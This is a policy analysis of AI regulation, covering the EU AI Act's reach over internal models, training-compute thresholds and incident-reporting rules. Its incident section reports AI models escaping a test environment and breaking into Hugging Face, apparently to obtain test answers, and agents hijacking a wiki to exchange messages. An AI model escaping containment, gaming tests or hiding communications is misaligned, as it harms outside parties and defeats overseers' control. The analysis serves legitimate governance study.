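The agent meets the definition of an AI system, and using it for recruitment carries duties if an instruction counts as a change of purpose. Those duties suit the risk well, but they fall on a haulage firm that controls neither the model nor the tools and may not realise it has become a provider. A rule requiring companies either to block foreseeable high-risk uses or to support them properly would fit better. The Act does require providers to consider foreseeable misuse, but only as part of the high-risk requirements, which do not apply to the Dublin company.

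For now, however, the answer to the fourth question is clearly "no", as it is for CV-sorting tools. The applicants' main protection is data protection law, which restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone.

### Models that never leave the company

Developers often use a model in-house before they sell it, and sometimes they never sell it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. The paper also cites an estimate by METR that in early 2026 the best models inside companies were about two months ahead of the best public ones. Developers use these internal models for programming and for research on the next generation of models, often with wide access to the company's own computers. Whether AI laws cover such models became an urgent question after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face,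 a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. An "internal-only research model" turned out to have played the largest confirmed part in the break-in.

Whether the Act applies depends on two terms from EU product law. "Placing on the market" means first making a system or model available on the EU market as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use, either to a deployer or for the provider's "own use in the Union". Under Article 2, the Act applies to AI systems in both cases, but for GPAI models the article mentions only placing on the market. A company that only uses its own model in-house therefore seems to be outside the rules for models.

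Pistillo argues that the EU AI Act often covers models used only in-house. Staff rarely use a bare model and instead work with a coding assistant or research agent, which is an AI system. When the company gives that assistant to staff in the EU, it puts the system into service for its own use. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, provides that a provider's own model counts as placed on the market once the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. If this is right, the model comes under the Act without any sale.

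He also argues from the Act's purpose. If the Act covers in-house systems but not in-house GPAI models, it regulates a company's weaker internal tools but not its strongest ones. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

The argument is weakest where it relies on a recital. EU courts use recitals to interpret articles, but a recital cannot override an article. Pistillo himself rejects a reading of another recital for this reason. Defenders of the companies can answer that lawmakers included "putting into service" for systems but left it out for models, presumably on purpose. Recital 97 also exempts a model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An AI developer might claim this exemption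 for an in-house research agent, though the claim is hard to accept if the agent helps build the company's next product.

The Act's exclusions for research and testing before release strengthen the companies' case. Zhang Ying's Huxiu commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) treats the exclusion of research models from the GPAI definition as a structural gap, since a research model that escapes its tests may be one the company never meant to release. Pistillo reads the testing exemption as ending when staff start using the system for real work, so the Act would not cover a model that only the evaluation team had run.

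Article 2 separately exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. The Act does not define "scientific", so Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals law, under which research counts as scientific if it is done under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to study deception would be exempt, but a system that designs better training methods for a commercial model would not. He admits that the analogy is uncertain, because some scientific projects, such as the particle accelerator at CERN, are enormous.

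| Situation | Does the AI Act probably apply to the model? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The company sells access in the EU | Yes, and its safety duties extend back into development | Little |
| Staff in the EU use it through an in-house assistant | Probably | How much weight Recital 97 can bear |
| Only staff outside the EU use it | Probably not | Whether using its output in the EU is enough |
| The company is testing it, and nobody uses it for work | Probably not | Where testing ends and use begins |
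| Researchers build it only to study its behaviour | No | What counts as "scientific" |

The third situation may be the most important, since the largest American developers do much of their research in California. Pistillo points out that the Act also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, so sending an agent's research results to colleagues in Paris might be enough to bring the agent under the Act. That argument is stronger for the system than for the model, but the testing duties for the most dangerous capabilities apply to the model.

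The Commission has begun to use its powers without settling whether the AI Act covers agents and models used in-house. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists evaluating models before release among those powers, but that power does not determine whether a developer had duties when something went wrong. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) identifies the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic as the first test. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, but that developers may not have to report future breaches.

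### How California's SB 53 handles internal use

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, avoids most of this argument by naming internal use explicitly. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that covers "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use" of their frontier models, as quoted by Pistillo. The duty applies whether or not the model is sold, and whether staff use the bare model or a system built around it.

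The duty is fairly light because the developer chooses its own methods, and the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. A developer could judge a break-in at another company to be well below that level, even though an agent that escapes its test environment is evidence about what a stronger one might do. Zhang notes that the law's main disclosure duties begin at deployment, so it influences training and testing only indirectly. According to Zhang, Illinois has gone further by including "development" among the activities that trigger its law.

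Timing explains only part of the difference in wording. EU negotiators settled the AI Act's terms in December 2023. California adopted SB 53 nearly two years later, after developers' own safety policies had begun to discuss models that automate AI research. The EU's code of practice already lists that capability as a source of systemic risk, but the code cannot extend the Act to a model that Article 2 leaves out, and the Commission cannot amend that article by delegated act. The Commission can publish its reading of the article or propose a new statute that mentions internal use.

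## Counting models: training-compute thresholds written into law

California's duties on internal use, like most legal duties on the most capable models, apply only above a set amount of training compute. The amounts date from 2023. Since then developers have used more compute to train their largest models, so a fixed threshold covers more models than its drafters expected. Developers have also learned to do more with less compute, so some very capable models stay below the threshold.

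### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers care about what a model can do, but nobody can test a model before it exists. A developer knows the training compute earlier because it has to reserve the chips. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, two to predict the token and four to work out how the parameter should change. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the figure in Epoch AI's list of large models.

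Compute is also expensive, so a threshold excludes universities and most small companies without a written exemption. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch estimates that its training took 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Models trained with more compute also tend to score higher on benchmarks, although the relationship is loose.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says such a threshold works only if regulators can reliably determine the compute used, the threshold separates riskier systems from safer ones, and it continues to do so as the field advances. The paper casts doubt on all three conditions. It found that none of the jurisdictions it examined could independently check developers' figures. The other two problems are harder to fix, and this one is probably the least important, since a large company takes a serious legal risk by lying to a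 regulator.

### The numbers in the texts

| Text | Threshold (operations) | What follows above it |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines, 2025 | More than 10²³, for models that generate language, or turn text into images or video | The model probably counts as general-purpose |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can contest |
| US executive order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025 | More than 10²⁶ | The developer had to report to the federal government |
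| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | The model is a "frontier model" |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | More than 10²⁶ | The same, in California's wording |
| Illinois's SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | The same |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act and its decree | At least 10²⁶ | The system is "high-performance AI" |

The state figures come from Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation. South Korea's law took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The law firm Cooley (2026) reports that operators of systems above the law's compute threshold may have to set up a risk management plan and measures to protect users. Baker Botts describes a draft safety notice that combined the threshold with risk-based criteria, so exceeding the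 threshold may not be enough on its own to trigger these duties.

The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations began with President Biden's executive order. No model on the market had reached it when he signed the order, and Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for the figure. The order also set a much lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. This was an early acknowledgment that a small model can be dangerous if it is trained on the right material, but the state laws didn't copy the lower threshold. The order also covered computing clusters that could exceed 10²⁰ operations a second and had fast enough networking. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days.

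The European threshold was lower from the start. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4, the best model available when negotiators settled the AI Act in December 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about twice the EU's threshold.

### Duties on the company and duties on the model

When a company has models both above and below a compute threshold, it matters whether the law attaches a duty to the company or to each model. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a single model using more than 10²⁶ operations. If its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million, it is a large frontier developer and has the strictest duties.

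Some of the duties then apply to the company as a whole. A large developer must publish its safety framework and send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use. Every frontier developer must let staff report serious dangers without retaliation. But the framework and the assessments cover the company's frontier models, and the other main duties apply model by model. The developer must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model it releases and report critical safety incidents involving one. If the same company releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, California requires no transparency report for it, however capable it is.

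The EU attaches its testing duties to each model. The Act's preamble defines training compute to include the operations used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

SB 53 likewise counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. It does not expressly address distillation, the training of a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. New York's law originally covered distilled models and set a minimum of $100 million in compute costs, but legislators removed both provisions in March 2026 to match California. Removing the distillation provision was a loss for safety, because a distilled model can inherit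 much of the larger model's ability even though its own training run may be far below the compute threshold.

### More models above the line

Epoch's list, which covers releases up to mid-2025, contains 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 also reached that level. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10²⁶, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶. By May 2025, Epoch had found at least 324 models that met the EU's lower threshold of 10²³.

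Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first estimates the compute used in the largest training run of each future year, based on investment in chips, performance per dollar and the length of the run. If past trends continue, that compute grows 4.6-fold a year. The paper then assumes that other models will be spread out below the largest one much as they have been since 2010, and samples from that distribution to count how many would exceed each threshold.

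| Scenario | Models above 10²⁶ by 2027 | Models above 10²⁶ by 2030 | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | New models within a tenth of the largest run, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion | 3 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion | 11 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | $1 trillion | 56 |

Even in the conservative case, dozens of models would exceed the threshold in California's law, up from none in 2023. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models above the EU's 10²⁵ line by the end of 2028. It relies mainly on Epoch's data, so it is not independent confirmation. If the Commission's evaluation unit still had 36 people, there would be about three to nine models per person, though companies will have withdrawn some of the older ones by then.

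These totals differ from what a regulator would count. Epoch includes only "notable" models, such as highly cited or record-setting ones, and counts a model and its retrained variants once, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are one entry. A law that counted each variant separately would give a higher number. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would pass the EU threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it despite requests from experts and governments.

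### The same ability for less compute

Algorithmic progress has the opposite effect on a fixed threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models and benchmarks on a single scale, so that models never tested on the same benchmark can be compared. It estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability level by a factor of about six each year, somewhat faster than earlier estimates.

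Suppose a capability takes 10²⁵ operations today and the requirement falls sixfold a year. In three years it will take 10²⁵ ÷ 6³ operations, or about 4.6 × 10²². That is below even the threshold the Commission uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
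| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

At the sixfold rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations drops below 10²⁵ in about fifteen months.

The calculation assumes that the gain is the same every year and at every scale. The assumption about scale is doubtful. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his made-up example, a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each token, is four times as efficient at 10²⁵ operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰. A gain measured on the largest models would then overstate the gain at 10²², so 4.6 × 10²² is probably too low. The direction of change is much less uncertain than its size.

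Developers can also get around a threshold without a new algorithm. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model, and using far more compute than usual when the model answers. The last adds nothing to training compute, so no training-compute threshold can capture it. *Beyond Training* compared the existing regimes and found that none ties a duty to inference, the computation used to run a model.

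### Anthropic's figures

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them considerably fewer. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. He added that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, covers his remarks. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread.

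In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates compute from chip supplies and prices, noted that the largest Claude models, Fable and Mythos, may be exceptions that used more than 10²⁶. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the Opus 4 series and has now lowered that estimate.

Published counts can contain the same error, because Epoch often has to infer compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve to models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to estimate another model's compute from its score. When Epoch tested the method on models with known figures, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, took 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU line, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The more efficiently a model was trained compared with the models behind the curve, the more the method overstates its compute. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains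 more efficiently than its rivals. If he is right, Epoch would be most likely to overestimate Anthropic's models.

Epoch rates its compute figures as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models, low-precision for fourteen, and speculative for ten. The disclosure concerns models released in 2026, after the list ends, so it does not directly correct any of these figures. But it casts doubt on the figure for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model. If that figure is wrong, Grok-3 is the only model on the list above California's threshold.

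Epoch's projections may be affected more, because they assume that companies' largest training runs grow roughly in step with their chip purchases. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, up from $433 million for all of 2023. Yet most of its 2026 models stayed under 10²⁶. Much of the money evidently went to serving customers and running experiments. If other companies do the same, the number of models above 10²⁶ will grow more slowly than Epoch expected, and more of the best models will fall below it.

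Under SB 53, a company can therefore be a large frontier developer while most of its new models carry no model-specific duties. McCandlish similarly argued that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. But he acknowledged that Anthropic doesn't know how much compute its rivals use, so the evidence for his claim would have to come from OpenAI. The EU's threshold has less of this problem, because a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is still well above it.

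### Do compute boundaries hold over time?

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested how well compute predicts what a model can do after its training is finished. They compared the scores on six benchmarks of about 5,000 existing models and some 2,000 that they evaluated themselves, nearly all with public weights and released between 2022 and 2026. For each benchmark, they drew a curve of the best score to expect at each level of pre-training compute, which is the compute used in the first stage of training, when a model learns from text. They placed the curve so that 98% of models scored on or below it. At 10²⁴ operations, the curves reach 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

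To test whether the curves hold over time, they sorted models on a public leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted a curve to one period and applied it to the next. On four benchmarks, which test general knowledge, graduate-level science and two kinds of reasoning, the share of newer models under the old curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. Newer models beat the old curve more often on hard mathematics and, to a lesser extent, on following instructions. Results were much the same for models released up to March 2026.

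This is the best evidence that a compute threshold can stay meaningful, but the test is easier to pass than it sounds. The curve is meant to sit above 98% of models, and it can't sit above more than 100%, so "within two points" means that up to 4% of the newer models beat it, twice the normal share. Those are the models a regulator is interested in. The evidence is also limited because most of the models are variants of other people's open models, and each period after the first lasts only three months.

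Zhang and colleagues also checked closed models, using Epoch's data on a graduate-level science test, and found that a curve of the same shape fitted well. If Epoch inferred some of the compute figures from benchmark scores, that check is partly circular.

The results seem to conflict with a sixfold yearly gain, which should raise every curve quickly. One possible explanation is that the gains are concentrated in subjects where a computer can check the answers and developers can use reinforcement learning, whose compute the curves leave out. Elsewhere in the study, the best expected score on hard mathematics for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models. On general knowledge it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept their advantage. Small newer models may have trained on more data, so size is only a rough substitute for compute.

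Breaking into computers resembles mathematics much more than general knowledge, because an exploit either works or doesn't. A compute threshold is therefore likely to become outdated fastest for one of the abilities that most worry lawmakers.

### Raising the line or lowering it

Growing budgets suggest raising the threshold, and better algorithms suggest lowering it. Which is right depends on what the line is for.

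To cover only the few most advanced models of the day, the threshold has to rise with the largest training runs. At Epoch's 4.6-fold yearly growth, 10²⁵ would become about 10²⁷ after three years. To cover every model above a fixed level of ability, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve, reaching 4.6 × 10²² over the same period at the sixfold yearly rate. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of about 21,000.

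The EU's text supports both raising and lowering the threshold. Its definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, a benchmark that shifts as models improve. But the clause that has the Commission amend the threshold, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as examples of reasons. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations, which favours a lower threshold, while better hardware makes a large number of operations cheaper, which favours a higher one. SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which suggests a fixed level of danger and therefore a falling threshold. The counterargument is that defences improve, so an ability to find software flaws that was alarming in 2024 may be harmless once every software company has the same tools. This argument holds up to a point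 for hacking, but much less well for biological weapons.

The political argument is about the same choice. Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) includes a post in which David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a bill drafted by Anthropic would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" at that level. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he puts the leading models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times higher. Two days later, Anthropic's figures showed that some models that advanced the frontier had used less than a tenth of that. Sacks's objection is stronger for start-ups, because their training runs will pass 10²⁵ as chips get cheaper. A revenue test like California's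 would exempt them until they grew, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

### What could replace the number

Regulators could instead measure ability directly. Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and regularly update a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks. The EU already lets the Commission classify models by benchmarks and other indicators. But Ho and colleagues note that the best models all score near the top of most benchmarks within years or even months, so a score written into law would need replacing about as often as a compute threshold.

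Scores also depend on how much compute a model may use during the test. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, shows that raising this limit changes both the measured ability of AI agents and how fast the frontier seems to move. A developer that wanted to stay under a legal score threshold could test with less compute. The abilities that matter are also getting harder to measure, as METR's evaluators warned in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Benchmarks also come too late to protect anyone during training, since the model has to exist first.

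A newer idea is to base limits on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the curve includes three unreleased models, and the latest, from November, has a much lower loss than the one before.

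Loss has a clear advantage over compute because it reflects improvements in algorithms. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers it an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It does not capture reinforcement learning, where models learn to write code and solve science problems. It is also easy to game, and a cap on it would push laboratories to do more of their training through reinforcement learning. Regulators could also compare loss figures from two companies only if both models predicted the same text and neither had seen it in training.

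Revenue and spending are easier to audit than compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that thresholds based on them, like compute thresholds, are common in regulation. They are weak indicators of danger, though, and spending thresholds also go out of date. At Anthropic's rate of growth, a company that spends $100 million a year on compute would spend more than $6 billion three years later.

A threshold could also be relative, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. In Epoch's median projection, this would cover only 11 new models in 2030, compared with a total of 235 above 10²⁶. But developers keep the size of their runs secret, so a company could not tell in advance whether its model was covered. Efficient developers would also escape coverage more easily than they do now.

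These faults explain why many researchers still defend compute as a first filter. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that pre-training compute has become a weaker guide as reinforcement learning and computation during use have grown, and concludes that any legal definition must be easy to change. *Beyond Training* treats a training threshold as a useful way to select models for closer review, so the rules for how those models are used must be written separately.

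A first filter can include too many models if a second step lets the harmless ones go. In the EU, providers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can add a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. SB 53 has neither mechanism, so its single threshold has to be right. For a law like this, a threshold of 10²⁵ combined with a test of company size is the safer choice on the present evidence, since including a harmless model mostly adds paperwork. It would still miss a small company that distils a powerful model, or an old model that becomes capable of more because its users let it run for a week.

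## Incident records: what happened where rules were missing, narrow or not yet in force

This section starts from recorded harms and traces which rules applied at the time. In each of the four cases below, the harm occurred before any rule addressed it, or while the rule was too narrow or not yet enforceable. Whether an earlier or better rule would have helped is a judgment, firmer in some cases than in others.

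### Sexualised images of real people

By 2025, websites that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes were a sizeable business. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, studied 85 of them that July and found that they had about 18.5 million visitors a month in total. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse material, counted 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before.

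In late December 2025, a mainstream product began doing the same thing. Users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, and its count of sexualised images included people in swimwear. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and blocked such edits of real people a few days later.

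The EU's Digital Services Act already required X to assess and reduce the risks of its platform, and the Commission opened an investigation on 26 January. In the United States, a federal law of May 2025 made it a crime to publish such images. But these rules applied to the people who post images and the platforms that host them. The gap was in the AI Act, which covered Grok as an AI system but did not expressly require its maker to prevent these images.

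The Digital Omnibus added a ban, which Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes in three parts. Companies may not sell a system in the EU for the purpose of making sexual abuse images of children or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Nobody may use a system professionally for that purpose. Companies also may not put a system on the market without reasonable safety measures against such images, which is the part that matters for a general tool like Grok. The ban covers images, video and audio, and has applied since 2 December 2026, 11 months after the Grok episode.

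That was quick for a statute, partly because of luck. The Commission had proposed the Omnibus five weeks before the episode, so lawmakers could attach the ban to that bill.

If a ban backed by fines had been in force in December 2025, it would probably have prevented most of the Grok images. The safeguard was not difficult, since X introduced one within about two weeks once governments objected. The main reason to doubt that a ban would have worked is that X already faced large fines under the Digital Services Act and launched the feature anyway. A ban is harder to enforce against dedicated nudification sites, because their operators often hide their identity and can move abroad.

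### Companion chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who also used the app, died in November 2023, and her family sued in September 2025.

When the two children died, no American state had a law on companion chatbots. Negligence and product liability law still applied, so these cases also test the argument that courts can manage without new statutes. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with several families. No court ruled on whether the app was defective, so other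 developers learned little about what the law required of them.

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, 20 months after Setzer's death, and California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users in some circumstances that they are talking to a machine. SB 243 also requires protections for users the operator knows are minors, including reminders to take a break, and lets injured users sue.

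New York's definition of a companion chatbot covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship, while California's covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs. The difference could decide whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT is covered. New York's wording might exclude it because nobody designed it as a companion, but people can plainly use it as one. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents have sued OpenAI.

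An earlier reminder rule would probably have changed little, because Character.AI already displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up. A required procedure for suicidal users might have helped more. According to Garcia's complaint, her son had told a chatbot about his suicidal thoughts, and the company announced a pop-up directing users to a crisis line only around the time she sued. Nobody can know whether a crisis line referral would have saved him. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and the company contested its responsibility.

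Lawsuits and publicity may also have done more than the statutes. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, which went further than either state required. This supports the case for relying on general law, though the change came only after children had died.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with the public models the company hosts. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and told law enforcement, but did not yet know whose AI was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI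 (2026) identified its own models as the source.

The harm was modest for a break-in of this kind, but the incident is evidence that a developer could lose control of its models during a test and that an outside company could be harmed as a result.

The EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied for almost a year, but commentators dispute whether they covered this test. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. The European Digital SME Alliance, a trade body for small technology companies, argues that OpenAI therefore had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. The other was a research prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules, because the AI Act exempts testing before release and the reporting duty applies to models on the market.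 Herbosch takes the opposite view.

Herbosch's position is more persuasive, because a model stays on the market when its developer also runs it in a test. But the duty then depends on whether the test happened to include a model already on the market. If OpenAI had tested only the prototype, the same break-in could have happened, and the legal claim on the company would have been much weaker.

### Two definitions of a reportable incident

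Even when the law covers a model, its developer has to report only certain events. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of the most capable models to report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act's definition of a serious incident lists four kinds of harm, and industry has criticised its terms as vague (DLA Piper, 2025). California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which it also defines in four parts, to the state's emergency services office within 15 days.

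| Law | What counts | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Death or serious harm to a person's health | No |
| AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Almost certainly not, since Hugging Face recovered |
| AI Act | Infringement of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | Possibly, if the intrusion exposed personal data |
| AI Act | Serious harm to property or the environment | Arguable, depending on whether compromised servers and data count |
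| SB 53 | Access to or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury | No |
| SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No |
| SB 53 | Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No |
| SB 53 | A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

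On a strict reading, neither law clearly required a report of the most prominent loss-of-control incident so far. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's models meet SB 53's compute threshold, because the company has not published their training compute. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, fills some of the gap by treating serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable, but it is voluntary.

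Both definitions mostly apply only after serious harm. That suits factory accidents, where the damage is what people want to prevent next time. With AI, an escape that does no harm may be the more useful warning. The fourth part of SB 53's definition doesn't require harm, but it covers only deception. The clearest fault in this case is that the duty fits it poorly. It is also unclear whether the rules covered the prototype, and the Commission had no enforcement powers on the day of the incident.

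OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Brando Benifei, Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from "a company blog post", according to the Chinese business news article *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Both accounts may be right, since neither article dates the notification and Parliament would not necessarily have heard of it.

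Other incidents show how much the definition leaves to the company. Euractiv found in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a May incident in which its agents had allegedly looked for a security flaw in RubyGems, a public software library. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the allegation. In another incident, agents took over a disused German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported this, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites the Commission's spokesman as confirming that it had, though he would not say when. The incident happened in the spring, so a report could have been months late.

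### The EU begins to enforce

The Commission's powers began on 2 August, about three weeks after the breach, and it first used them on 24 August, when it made requests to providers. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that these requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. According to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, companies with models in the systemic-risk class had to answer additional questions about their testing and reporting duties. He described the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on others' models, through which it can learn of problems that a developer doesn't disclose.

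On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October it sent requests to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three organisations during tests. In November it sent more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

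By 6 December the EU was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around the research exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That theory has some force for a marketed model, because the duty to assess its risks starts before release and continues afterwards, but it is weaker for a prototype that never reaches the market. No court has ruled on it.

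Starting enforcement a year earlier would probably not have prevented the breach. The weakness was in the security of one company's test environment, and the AI Office's small evaluation unit probably would not have found it by reading documents. Enforcement might have made OpenAI more careful in general, but that is speculation.

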